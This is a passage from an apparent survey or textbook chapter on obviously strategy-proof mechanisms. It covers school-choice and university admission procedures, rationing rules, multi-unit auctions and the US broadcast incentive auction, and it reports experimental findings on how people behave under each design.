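|---|---|
| **Schools 1 to 4** | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| **School 5** | a, c, b, e, d, f |
| **School 6** | b, a, d, c, f, e |

Students must fall into groups, and in every group of three or more, all the schools but two must rank the members identically. Those two schools may only swap neighbours in that ranking, one starting with the first pair and the other with the second. Thomas had hoped to find new cases that would be useful in practice and concluded that there were none.

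In every OSP version of deferred acceptance, each student moves at most twice. At a school where she doesn't have top priority, a student with higher priority may still take the place later, so the mechanism can rarely promise it to her. Top trading cycles is somewhat more flexible, because the mechanism can offer a student more schools as others leave. Peter Troyan has worked out which priorities make an OSP version of top trading cycles possible.

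### Applying to one school at a time

An organiser can use a tree even if it doesn't make the right choice obvious. In iterative deferred acceptance, students apply to one school at a time. After each step they learn whether the school has kept or rejected them, and only those without a place apply again. The natural strategy is to apply to one's favourite school among those still available. If everyone does this, the result is the same as in deferred acceptance.

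But applying in true order isn't a dominant strategy, because students can react to one another. Suppose the schools publish the lowest priority they have accepted so far, Ann's favourite is Park, and Bob and Carol both apply to Hill, which rejects Carol. If Ann starts at Park, Carol may apply there next and displace her. If Carol applies to Lake whenever someone else is already there, Ann does better to start at Lake. Carol then displaces her, and Ann moves to Park, where she stays. Applying in true order is still the best reply if everyone else does so, whatever the others' preferences are. The number-picking game lost its dominant strategies in the same way when players could see each other's moves.

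Theory therefore predicts better play with submitted lists. Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, tested this prediction with 288 students in Berlin. They played 20 rounds in groups of eight, with eight universities that had one place each. A place was worth €22 at a student's favourite university and less at the others, down to €1. Students knew everyone's preferences but only their own exam grades, which determined their priority. In one treatment they submitted lists, and in two they applied step by step. In one of the step-by-step treatments, they also saw each university's cutoff, the lowest grade it had accepted so far.

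| | Lists | Step by step, no cutoffs | Step by step, with cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed true preferences, all rounds** | 48% | 64% | 70% |
| **Followed true preferences, last ten rounds** | 55% | 74% | 82% |
| **Stable matching, all rounds** | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| **Stable matching, last ten rounds** | 48% | 68% | 77% |

Both step-by-step versions did significantly better than lists, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The test of honesty was stricter for lists, because students had to rank all eight universities correctly, but the result was the same when Bó and Hakimov checked only the entries down to the university a student got. Total earnings hardly differed. The step-by-step versions mainly reduced the number of students who lost a place to someone with a lower grade.

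The most common mistake was to skip a university that seemed out of reach. Students did this more often if they had low grades or if their favourite university was popular. Misreporting cost them €2.37 on average when they submitted lists and between €1.60 and €1.72 in the step-by-step versions.

Bó and Hakimov conclude that making one choice at a time worked better than submitting a list because it gave people feedback. A student who skips her favourite to be safe, and is rejected anyway, learns at once that her plan has failed, whereas with a list she sees only her final place. They also considered whether making one choice is simply easier than writing a long list. If that were the reason, the advantage should have come from the later choices, but it was greatest at the top of the list, where the two formats require much the same decision. They expected feedback to matter in auctions too,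 so that a clock would help less if it hid rivals' exits, as happened in the Berlin auctions.

The benefit may depend on the size of the market. In a similar 2018 experiment with four schools, Flip Klijn and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of stable matchings. Their participants also knew everyone's priorities, which left less uncertainty for feedback to resolve.

### Picking from a menu

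Bó and Hakimov later extended the idea to other rules. Their pick-an-object mechanisms use tentative picks, as their version of serial dictatorship does, and each student receives the last object she picked.

For top trading cycles, every student starts by picking from all the schools. Students in a closed loop get their picks and leave. A student whose pick has been taken by someone else picks again from the schools that remain. Always picking one's favourite is again a best reply when the others do the same, but the proof doesn't show that it is a dominant strategy.

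Some rules can't be run this way. Suppose there are four objects, Ann gets her favourite, and Bob gets whichever he prefers of the two that Ann likes least. This rule is strategy-proof. But after Ann picks her favourite, the organiser still doesn't know which two she likes least. To find out, he would have to offer her another menu, which would take away the object she is supposed to get. Bó and Hakimov prove that a rule avoids this problem if, whenever the picks so far don't settle the outcome, they show that at least one person can't keep the object she picked. Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles both satisfy this condition.

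In their experiment, people followed their true preferences more often under top trading cycles when they picked from menus than when they submitted lists, and the outcomes were more efficient. Where an OSP version existed, it produced the most truthful choices overall, so menus are most useful where the schools' priorities make an OSP version impossible.

### Explaining the lists better

Organisers who want to keep a single list, where honesty is a dominant strategy, can try to explain why. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski doubted that this would help, because their result suggested there might be no way to describe deferred acceptance that makes its strategy-proofness clearer.

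*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) extends the menu descriptions already tried for auctions to matching, in a way meant to show students that ranking schools truthfully is best. To explain the procedure to a student, Ann, the organiser first runs it without her, with the schools applying to the students. Ann's menu consists of every school that prefers her to the student it ended up with, and she gets the school on this menu that she ranked highest.

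In our market, with the students' original rankings, Hill and Lake first approach Bob, and Park approaches Carol. Bob chooses Hill, so Lake approaches Carol, who prefers Lake to Park. Park then approaches Bob, who stays with Hill, so Park's place remains free. Ann has priority over Bob at Hill but not over Carol at Lake. Her menu is therefore Hill and Park, and she gets Hill, as she did under the usual description.

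As in the auction, Ann can't change her menu, and an honest list gets her the best school on it. Proving this from the usual description takes technical mathematics. Describing the menu doesn't change the mechanism, so honesty still isn't obviously dominant. Ann doesn't know the menu when she writes her list, and one list might get her Hill from one menu while a different list gets her Lake from another menu. But she can understand why honesty is best without going through the possible menus one by one.

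Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and colleagues tested such a description in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) and found that it improved understanding more than behaviour. They measured understanding of strategy-proofness with eighteen questions, separately from understanding of the procedure's steps and from the rankings participants submitted. Some questions were about which outcomes were logically possible, and others were about how to earn the most.

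Bó and Hakimov's 2020 experiment also suggests that knowing the steps isn't enough to get people to follow their true preferences. Before the first round, participants could earn €2 by working out an allocation correctly. In the step-by-step versions, those who succeeded were 13 to 16 percentage points more likely to follow their true preferences afterwards than those who failed. When participants submitted lists instead, those who succeeded were no more likely to do so.

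### Admissions in several rounds

Several countries run university admissions in rounds. Bó and Hakimov (2022), in *The iterative deferred acceptance mechanism*, describe three such systems, including the rules that Brazil used in 2010:

| | Germany | Brazil | Inner Mongolia, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicants** | More than 180,000 in winter 2015/16 | More than two million a year | More than 200,000 a year |
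| **What they do** | Rank up to 12 programmes, then accept, hold or reject offers for 32 days | Choose one programme on each of four days | Choose one programme and change it freely for 60 or 180 minutes |
| **What they see** | Offers as they arrive | Cutoff grades after each day | Cutoff grades in real time |
| **What counts** | An accepted offer, or the original list if they accept none | The choice on the last day | The choice when time runs out, with the highest-scoring students going first |

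The Brazilian and Chinese systems resemble iterative deferred acceptance, but students with a tentative place can give it up and apply elsewhere. Cutoffs can therefore fall as well as rise, and an applicant whose grade is above today's cutoff can't be sure of a place tomorrow. An earlier version of the paper found that this happened often in Brazil in 2016.

Switching also makes new manipulations possible. Suppose our three students use the Brazilian rules, and their exam grades match the schools' priorities. If each applies every day to the best school still open to them, the four days follow the four steps of deferred acceptance, and Carol ends up at Park. Her application to Lake on day 1 sets off a chain of rejections that makes her lose her place there on day 3. If she instead waits until day 3 to apply to Lake, Ann loses her place there and moves to Hill on day 4. Hill then drops Bob,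 who has no time to apply elsewhere, so Carol keeps her place at Lake and Bob ends up without a school.

Groups can manipulate the cutoffs too. Four students compete for three places, and all the colleges rank them by the same exam. The top student wants college 2, and the others prefer college 1. If everyone applies honestly, the second-best student gets college 1 and the weakest gets nothing. But suppose the top student holds the place at college 1 for the first three days. The second-best student sees a cutoff above her grade and applies to college 2. On the last day, the top student moves to college 2, which leaves the second-best student without a place, and the weakest student gets into college 1.

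Manipulating cutoffs like this would be hard at a university with thousands of places, but applicants choose individual programmes. In Brazil in January 2016, the median option had five places. China News reported that organisers in Inner Mongolia saw applications shift two or three minutes before the deadline and took this as evidence that high schools were using their best students to hold places for weaker ones. Bó and Hakimov found no such reports from Brazil, but they found a YouTube video that explains how to manipulate cutoffs this way.

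Their iterative mechanism prevents both tricks by making students keep their current choice unless that college rejects them, so cutoffs can only rise. To limit the number of rounds, the organiser can let students submit short rankings in each round instead of single choices.

In Germany's system, a student who accepts an early offer may miss a better one that arrives later. The final stage uses deferred acceptance with colleges proposing, which isn't strategy-proof for students, so they can sometimes do better by rejecting offers or submitting a false list. Julien Grenet, YingHua He and Dorothea Kübler found that students were significantly more likely to accept a programme that had made them an early offer, although such programmes were not more desirable.

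This is hard to explain if students begin with fixed preferences, as the theory of deferred acceptance assumes. According to Bó and Hakimov, Grenet and colleagues suggest that preferences form during the process and that people want to avoid regret. They also point out that researching universities takes effort, and that students who have an offer know which ones are worth researching. On that view, rounds help applicants decide what they want as well as how to apply for it, which an honest list submitted at the start can't do. France replaced deferred acceptance with a system of successive offers in 2018, after complaints that the old procedure was opaque. Applicants there have five days to answer an offer early in the process and one day towards the end.

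In Inner Mongolia, there is a tree that would make the right choice obvious. All the colleges use the same exam grades, so students could pick in order of their scores, and the result would be stable. But with more than 200,000 students taking ten seconds each, this would take over three weeks, day and night. The province instead divides students into 8 to 11 tiers by score and finalises admissions one tier at a time. Students never compete with anyone in a lower tier, but they still have to guess what others in their own tier will do.

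## Rationing, multi-unit auctions and the US broadcast spectrum auction

In serial dictatorship each person chooses once, and so has one chance to go wrong. Other dynamic procedures break a decision into many small ones. Someone who gets each small decision right 95 percent of the time gets seven in a row right only about 70 percent of the time. If the result depends on two such people, both get all seven right about 49 percent of the time. A step-by-step version therefore does better than a single request only if it makes each decision much easier.

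### Sharing 20 hours of work

Suppose Ann and Bob are teaching assistants who must split 20 hours of tutoring. Each has an ideal number of hours and likes a result less the further it is from that number in either direction. For each of them, the uniform rule takes the range between 10 hours and the hours that would remain if the other's request were met in full, and assigns the amount in that range closest to their own request.

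| Ann asks for | Bob asks for | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **17** | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| **3** | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| **3** | 4 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, Bob's request leaves 15 hours, so Ann can get anything from 10 to 15. She can't change this range, and an honest request gets her the best amount in it, so the rule is strategy-proof. But honesty isn't obviously dominant. If Ann's ideal is 5, an honest request might leave her with 10 hours, if Bob also wants few. Asking for 4 might get her exactly 5, if Bob asks for 15.

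In 2023 Arribillaga, Massó and Neme devised an obviously strategy-proof (OSP) version. Ann and Bob both start at 10 hours, and each asks for 9, 10 or 11. If one asks for 9 and the other for 11, they move to those amounts. Otherwise both keep 10 and the procedure ends. Each person's hours then keep changing by one in the same direction as before until somebody stops. If Ann's ideal is 17 hours and Bob's is 5, they move from 11 and 9 to 15 and 5, where Bob stops. Each has then made six decisions.

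This version is also one-step simple. Ann can always plan to move one hour towards her ideal and stop at her next turn, and this plan never takes her further from her ideal. Few rules that let more than one person influence the result have such a simple version, so the uniform rule is a good test of the theory.

### More correct decisions without better outcomes

Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, ran the experiment with 160 participants at Texas A&M University. In each of 12 rounds, participants shared 20 units with a new partner and could see both ideal amounts. They earned 20 points minus the distance between their ideal and what they got. Each participant played one of four versions:

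- Direct: both partners submit a request at the same time.
- Sequential: one partner submits a request, and the other sees it before responding.
- Step by step: the OSP version.
- Direct with feedback: each partner sees the other's tentative request and what her own possible requests would bring, and only the final requests count.

The table shows how often pairs reached the outcome that the uniform rule prescribes for their true ideals.

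| | Direct | Sequential | Step by step | Direct with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All pairs** | 49% | 54% | 44% | 74% |
| **Pairs who should split equally** | 83% | 66% | 72% | 92% |
| **Pairs who should split unequally** | 32% | 48% | 30% | 65% |

The step-by-step version did no better than the direct one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet participants made the right choice in 68 percent of their step-by-step decisions, while only 35 percent of direct requests were honest. This comparison makes the step-by-step version look better than it is, because a guess is much more likely to be right among two or three options than among 21 possible requests. Over whole sequences of decisions, at most 46 percent of step-by-step play was consistent with honesty.

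Brown and colleagues attribute the disappointing outcomes mainly to mistakes that accumulate over several moves. A second reason is that many dishonest requests in the direct version are harmless. If the two people's ideals are 13 and 3, they get the right outcome of 13 and 7 whenever the first asks for 13 and the second asks for anything from 0 to 7. In the step-by-step version, however, stopping too early usually changes the outcome.

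People made mistakes much more often in their first and last decisions than in between. Only 57 percent of first requests were in the right direction, and people who had reached their ideal stopped only 61 percent of the time. When the hours were moving away from their ideal from the start, people stopped 28 percent of the time. People who were moving towards their ideal and had not reached it continued 95 percent of the time. A pair with ideals of 4 and 16 has to make five such moves, so even this error rate would throw about 40 percent of pairs off course.

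The poor first requests are a problem for the theory, because for three-quarters of them the right choice was strongly obviously dominant. A person whose ideal is 3 gets 13 points by staying at 10 units. If she asks for 9, she gets at least 13, and even if she forgets to stop and ends up with nothing, she gets 17. Still, only 55 percent of these requests were right. Many errors don't change the outcome, because a partner who also wants less will keep the split equal. But 28 percent of the pairs who should have split equally didn't, which can happen only if one of them asks to move in the wrong direction.

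Feedback helped in two ways. Tentative requests were usually close to final ones, so people could respond to them, and 88 percent of final requests were best replies to the partner's. People also saw their partner's request change, which gave them a reason to be honest, because only an honest request remains a best reply whatever the partner requests. About half of the final requests were honest, compared with 37 percent among second movers in the sequential version, who saw one fixed request and could often do equally well with several answers. If one partner is honest and the other responds as well as possible, the uniform outcome follows.

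The feedback result comes from only 24 participants in two groups. The step-by-step sessions took place in 2021 and the others in 2017, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Participants also knew each other's ideals, which real colleagues often don't. Feedback lets a partner react to a participant's tentative requests, so honesty may no longer be a dominant strategy in the whole interaction. Brown and colleagues treat the final requests as an ordinary simultaneous choice.

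### Bidding for several units

Buyers also face many decisions when an auction sells several identical units, such as blocks of electricity or government bonds. Suppose a seller has three units and each bidder wants at most two:

| | Value of a first unit | Value of a second unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | $10 | $7 |
| **Bob** | $9 | $4 |
| **Carol** | $6 | $2 |

Suppose the three highest bids win and winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit. If Ann bids honestly, she wins two units at $6 each and gains $5. If she bids for only one unit, the price falls to $4 and she gains $6. She therefore has a reason to hide part of her demand.

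The multi-unit Vickrey auction removes this reason by charging each winner the bids that she displaces. Without Ann, the units would go to the bids of $9, $6 and $4. She wins two units and displaces the bids of $6 and $4, so she pays $10 and gains $7. Bob displaces only Carol's bid of $6, so he pays $6. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy, but the auction requires a separate bid for every unit, and the payment rule is hard to follow.

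Lawrence Ausubel's 2004 clock version produces the same result. The price rises, and at each price the bidders state how many units they still want, a number they can never increase. When a bidder's rivals together want fewer units than are for sale, she clinches the difference, meaning she is certain to get those units and pays the current price for them.

| Price | Ann wants | Bob wants | Carol wants | Units clinched |
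|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$2** | 2 | 2 | 1 | None |
| **$4** | 2 | 1 | 1 | Ann clinches one at $4 |
| **$6** | 2 | 1 | 0 | Ann clinches another and Bob clinches one, both at $6 |

At $4, Bob and Carol want two of the three units between them, so one must go to Ann. Continuing to bid for a second unit can't raise the price of the one she has clinched, so she should reduce her demand only when the price passes what a unit is worth to her. Economists call this strategy sincere bidding.

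Zhang points out that the auction is nonetheless not OSP for anyone who wants two or more units. Suppose the price is $3. If Ann bids sincerely, her rivals might outlast her and leave her with nothing. If she immediately reduces her demand to one unit, she might clinch it at $3 and gain $7. A bidder who leaves a single-object clock auction knows she will get nothing, but Ann can't be sure of her result whichever option she picks.

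In 2009, John Kagel and Dan Levin compared the sealed Vickrey auction with two versions of Ausubel's auction. In one version, bidders could see when their rivals dropped out. Zhang reports that bidding in this version was significantly closer to sincere bidding than in either of the other two auctions. Yet it is the only one in which sincere bidding isn't dominant. For example, if Bob plans to keep bidding while Ann wants two units and give up as soon as she wants one, Ann does better to cut her demand early. Sincere bidding is still best if the others bid sincerely.

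This result doesn't fit either of the main explanations for why clocks work. None of the three versions is OSP for these bidders. Zhang's theory predicts that Ausubel's clock will help even with dropouts hidden, because at each price a bidder compares wanting a unit with giving it up. Zhang attributes the benefit of seeing dropouts to learning from the environment, as he does for single-object clocks. He proposes testing a clock that asks about one unit at a time, and another that runs only after bidders submit sealed bids.

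### A price that only gets worse

We can say exactly what an OSP mechanism looks like when each participant is either in or out. Li considers situations in which each person has one private number, the value of being in, and may also pay or receive money. These situations include auctions in which each bidder wants one object, procurement in which each supplier can fill one contract, and decisions on whether to build something that everyone will use.

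Li's Theorem 3 states that in these situations every OSP mechanism is essentially a personal-clock auction, and every personal-clock auction is OSP for some rule. In a personal-clock auction, each participant chooses between a sure thing and a tentative alternative whose price only gets worse for her. In an ascending auction, a bidder can leave with nothing or offer to buy at a rising price. In a procurement auction, a supplier can keep her goods or offer to sell them at a falling price.

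The price has to move in one direction because otherwise neither staying nor leaving would be an obvious choice. Suppose a bidder values an object at $10 and the price is $12, but it might later drop to $5. If she leaves, she misses a possible gain of $5, but if she stays, she might have to buy at $12. When the price can only rise, she can safely leave at $12.

The clocks are personal because people can face different prices, and one person's price can depend on what others have done. For instance, an organiser can raise the price faster for a large company than for a small one. Li's theorem also means the organiser doesn't have to search through every possible game tree, but it applies only when each person is simply in or out, so it doesn't cover Ann's demand for two units.

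### Buying television channels back

The most prominent use of these ideas was the US incentive auction of 2016–17. The Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights so that it could sell the freed frequencies for wireless internet.

Li describes the buying side roughly as follows. The Commission made each station an opening offer. In each round, the station could quit, which meant staying on the air without payment, or continue. If it continued, the Commission either bought its rights at the current price or made a lower offer in the next round. A station should continue while the offer is worth more to it than staying on the air, and quit once it is worth less. This strategy is obviously dominant, for the same reason as in an ascending auction.

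Deciding which stations to buy was the difficult part, because stations whose signals interfere can't share a channel. Suppose one channel remains in a region with three stations, North, Centre and South. Centre interferes with the other two, which are far enough apart to share the channel. Staying on the air is worth $4 million to North, $5 million to Centre and $3 million to South.

If all three offers fall together, Centre quits first, at $5 million, and takes the channel. North and South no longer fit, so the Commission has to buy both for $5 million each, removing stations worth $7 million to keep one worth $5 million. If Centre's offer is instead always twice as high as the others', because Centre blocks two stations, North quits first, at $4 million, when Centre's offer is $8 million. Centre no longer fits, so it sells for $8 million. South still fits beside North, so its offer keeps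 falling until it quits too. The Commission pays $8 million instead of $10 million, and the more valuable pair stays on the air. Personal clocks allow this adjustment without changing any station's best strategy.

A sealed-bid Vickrey auction would have found the best combination for the bids and paid Centre $7 million, the value of the stations that its departure makes room for. This is easy with three stations. The real problem had up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million pairs that would interfere on some channel, and computers can't reliably solve problems of this class exactly. Vickrey payments are also very sensitive to small errors, because each one is the difference between two large totals. If the stations remaining on the air were worth a total of $10 billion, a solution within 1 percent of the best could be off by $100 million, which might exceed the whole payment to a station.

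In a clock auction, the organiser only has to check whether a station still fits beside those that have quit. If the computer can't find an answer in time, the organiser can buy the station at its current offer. This may cost more than necessary, but it doesn't give the station a reason to bid differently. A station that sells doesn't reveal the lowest price it would have accepted. Li credits Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal's 2020 study with showing that such auctions have advantages for privacy and for keeping payments within a budget.

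The Commission sold the freed frequencies for $19.8 billion and paid about $10 billion of this to 175 stations. Most stations lacked the computing power to check its calculations, but Li argues that they could see that honest bidding was best without checking them. Even if Li is right, the Commission could have set its offers badly or kept the wrong stations.

### Owners of several stations

The argument for simplicity also assumes that each station has a separate owner. Suppose three stations all interfere with each other and only one can stay on the air. One company owns X, worth $2 million if it stays, and Y, worth $6 million. Someone else owns Z, worth $4 million. All three receive the same falling offer.

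| | Company bids honestly | Company withdraws Y early |
|---|---|---|
| **Y quits at** | $6 million | $9 million |
| **X and Z each sell for** | $6 million | $9 million |
| **Company's total, including Y** | $12 million | $15 million |
| **Commission pays** | $12 million | $18 million |

The company gains because Y's departure stops X's price from falling. Y would have stayed on the air anyway, so the company loses nothing by withdrawing it early. In other cases the company might keep a station it would otherwise have sold and still gain overall.

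This is consistent with the finding that groups can't profitably cheat in OSP mechanisms. *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2025) strengthens that finding by showing that any rule with an OSP mechanism also has one in which honesty is obviously dominant for groups. But under its definition, a group's plan succeeds only if every member gains individually. Y is no better off in the example, so two separate owners would not both gain unless X's owner paid Y's, whereas a company that owns both stations cares only about the total.

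An owner of two stations is in much the same position as Ann when she wants two units. The wireless companies that bought the freed frequencies also wanted several licences each, so Li's theorem doesn't cover them either. Some television stations could also accept a smaller payment to move to a less desirable band, so they had more choices than staying in the auction or leaving it.

### What an organiser gives up

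Requiring OSP can rule out nearly every reasonable way of making a decision. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, study groups that must choose a plan before they know the circumstances. Suppose Ann and Bob are planning an outing without knowing the weather. One strategy-proof rule lets Ann decide where they go if it rains and Bob decide if it is sunny. Other strategy-proof rules let one of them choose which weather to decide for, or let them swap if both prefer to.

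None of these rules has an OSP version. Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely, and Ann values the cinema at 10, the museum at 9 and a football match at 0. If she honestly picks the cinema for rain, Bob might pick football for sunshine, which gives her 5 on average. If she picks the museum, he might pick the cinema, which gives her 9.5. Letting Bob decide first would solve her problem but leave him with the same one. Panda and Pramanik prove that if a rule must choose any plan that is everyone's favourite, the only rules with OSP mechanisms are dictatorships, in which one person decides everything. The result holds when there are at least two people, three possible outcomes and two circumstances.

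Yet Ann's decision is easy, because picking the cinema instead of the museum raises her average by half a point whatever Bob does. The number-picking game fails the OSP test for the same reason. The dictatorship result therefore shows how restrictive the formal test is in this setting, but it doesn't show that people would struggle with every rule the test excludes.

The restriction is much milder in the problem that Valenzuela-Stookey (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice*, examines. A hospital wants to assign cases to the doctors who handle them best, but each doctor can insist on her present workload and only she knows which cases she finds burdensome. The hospital could let each doctor choose one of three options:

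- Keep her present mix of operations and consultations.
- Accept extra operations, with one consultation fewer for each.
- Give up operations, with two extra consultations for each.

The doctor picks a direction, and the hospital decides how far to go, if at all. A doctor who finds an operation half as burdensome as a consultation should accept extra operations, because at worst nothing changes, which is also the best the third option could give her. A doctor who finds an operation one and a half times as burdensome should keep her present mix, because either trade would add to her burden.

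Valenzuela-Stookey proves that, among mechanisms in which each person picks from a menu of sets of possible workloads, the OSP ones all have essentially this form. Each person either has no choice or picks a direction of trade from her present workload, and the directions must differ enough that she can't want more than one. With two kinds of task, a menu needs at most three options. If giving people a choice can help the organiser, even in a mechanism where honesty is best only on average, some menu of this kind helps too, though the gain may be smaller. Finding the best menu is computationally hard.

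A complicated mechanism can sometimes give the organiser a better expected result than any simple one, even when participants are easily confused. Li and Dworczak (2021) show in *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* that this can be true however participants resolve their confusion, although the organiser can no longer predict exactly what they will do. In the rationing experiment, an organiser who insisted on an OSP procedure would not have used the version with feedback, which worked best.

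Which format is better depends on the organiser's goal. Sealed bidders in Li's experiment still bid too high after some practice, so a seller who cared only about revenue would have had a reason to keep the confusing format.
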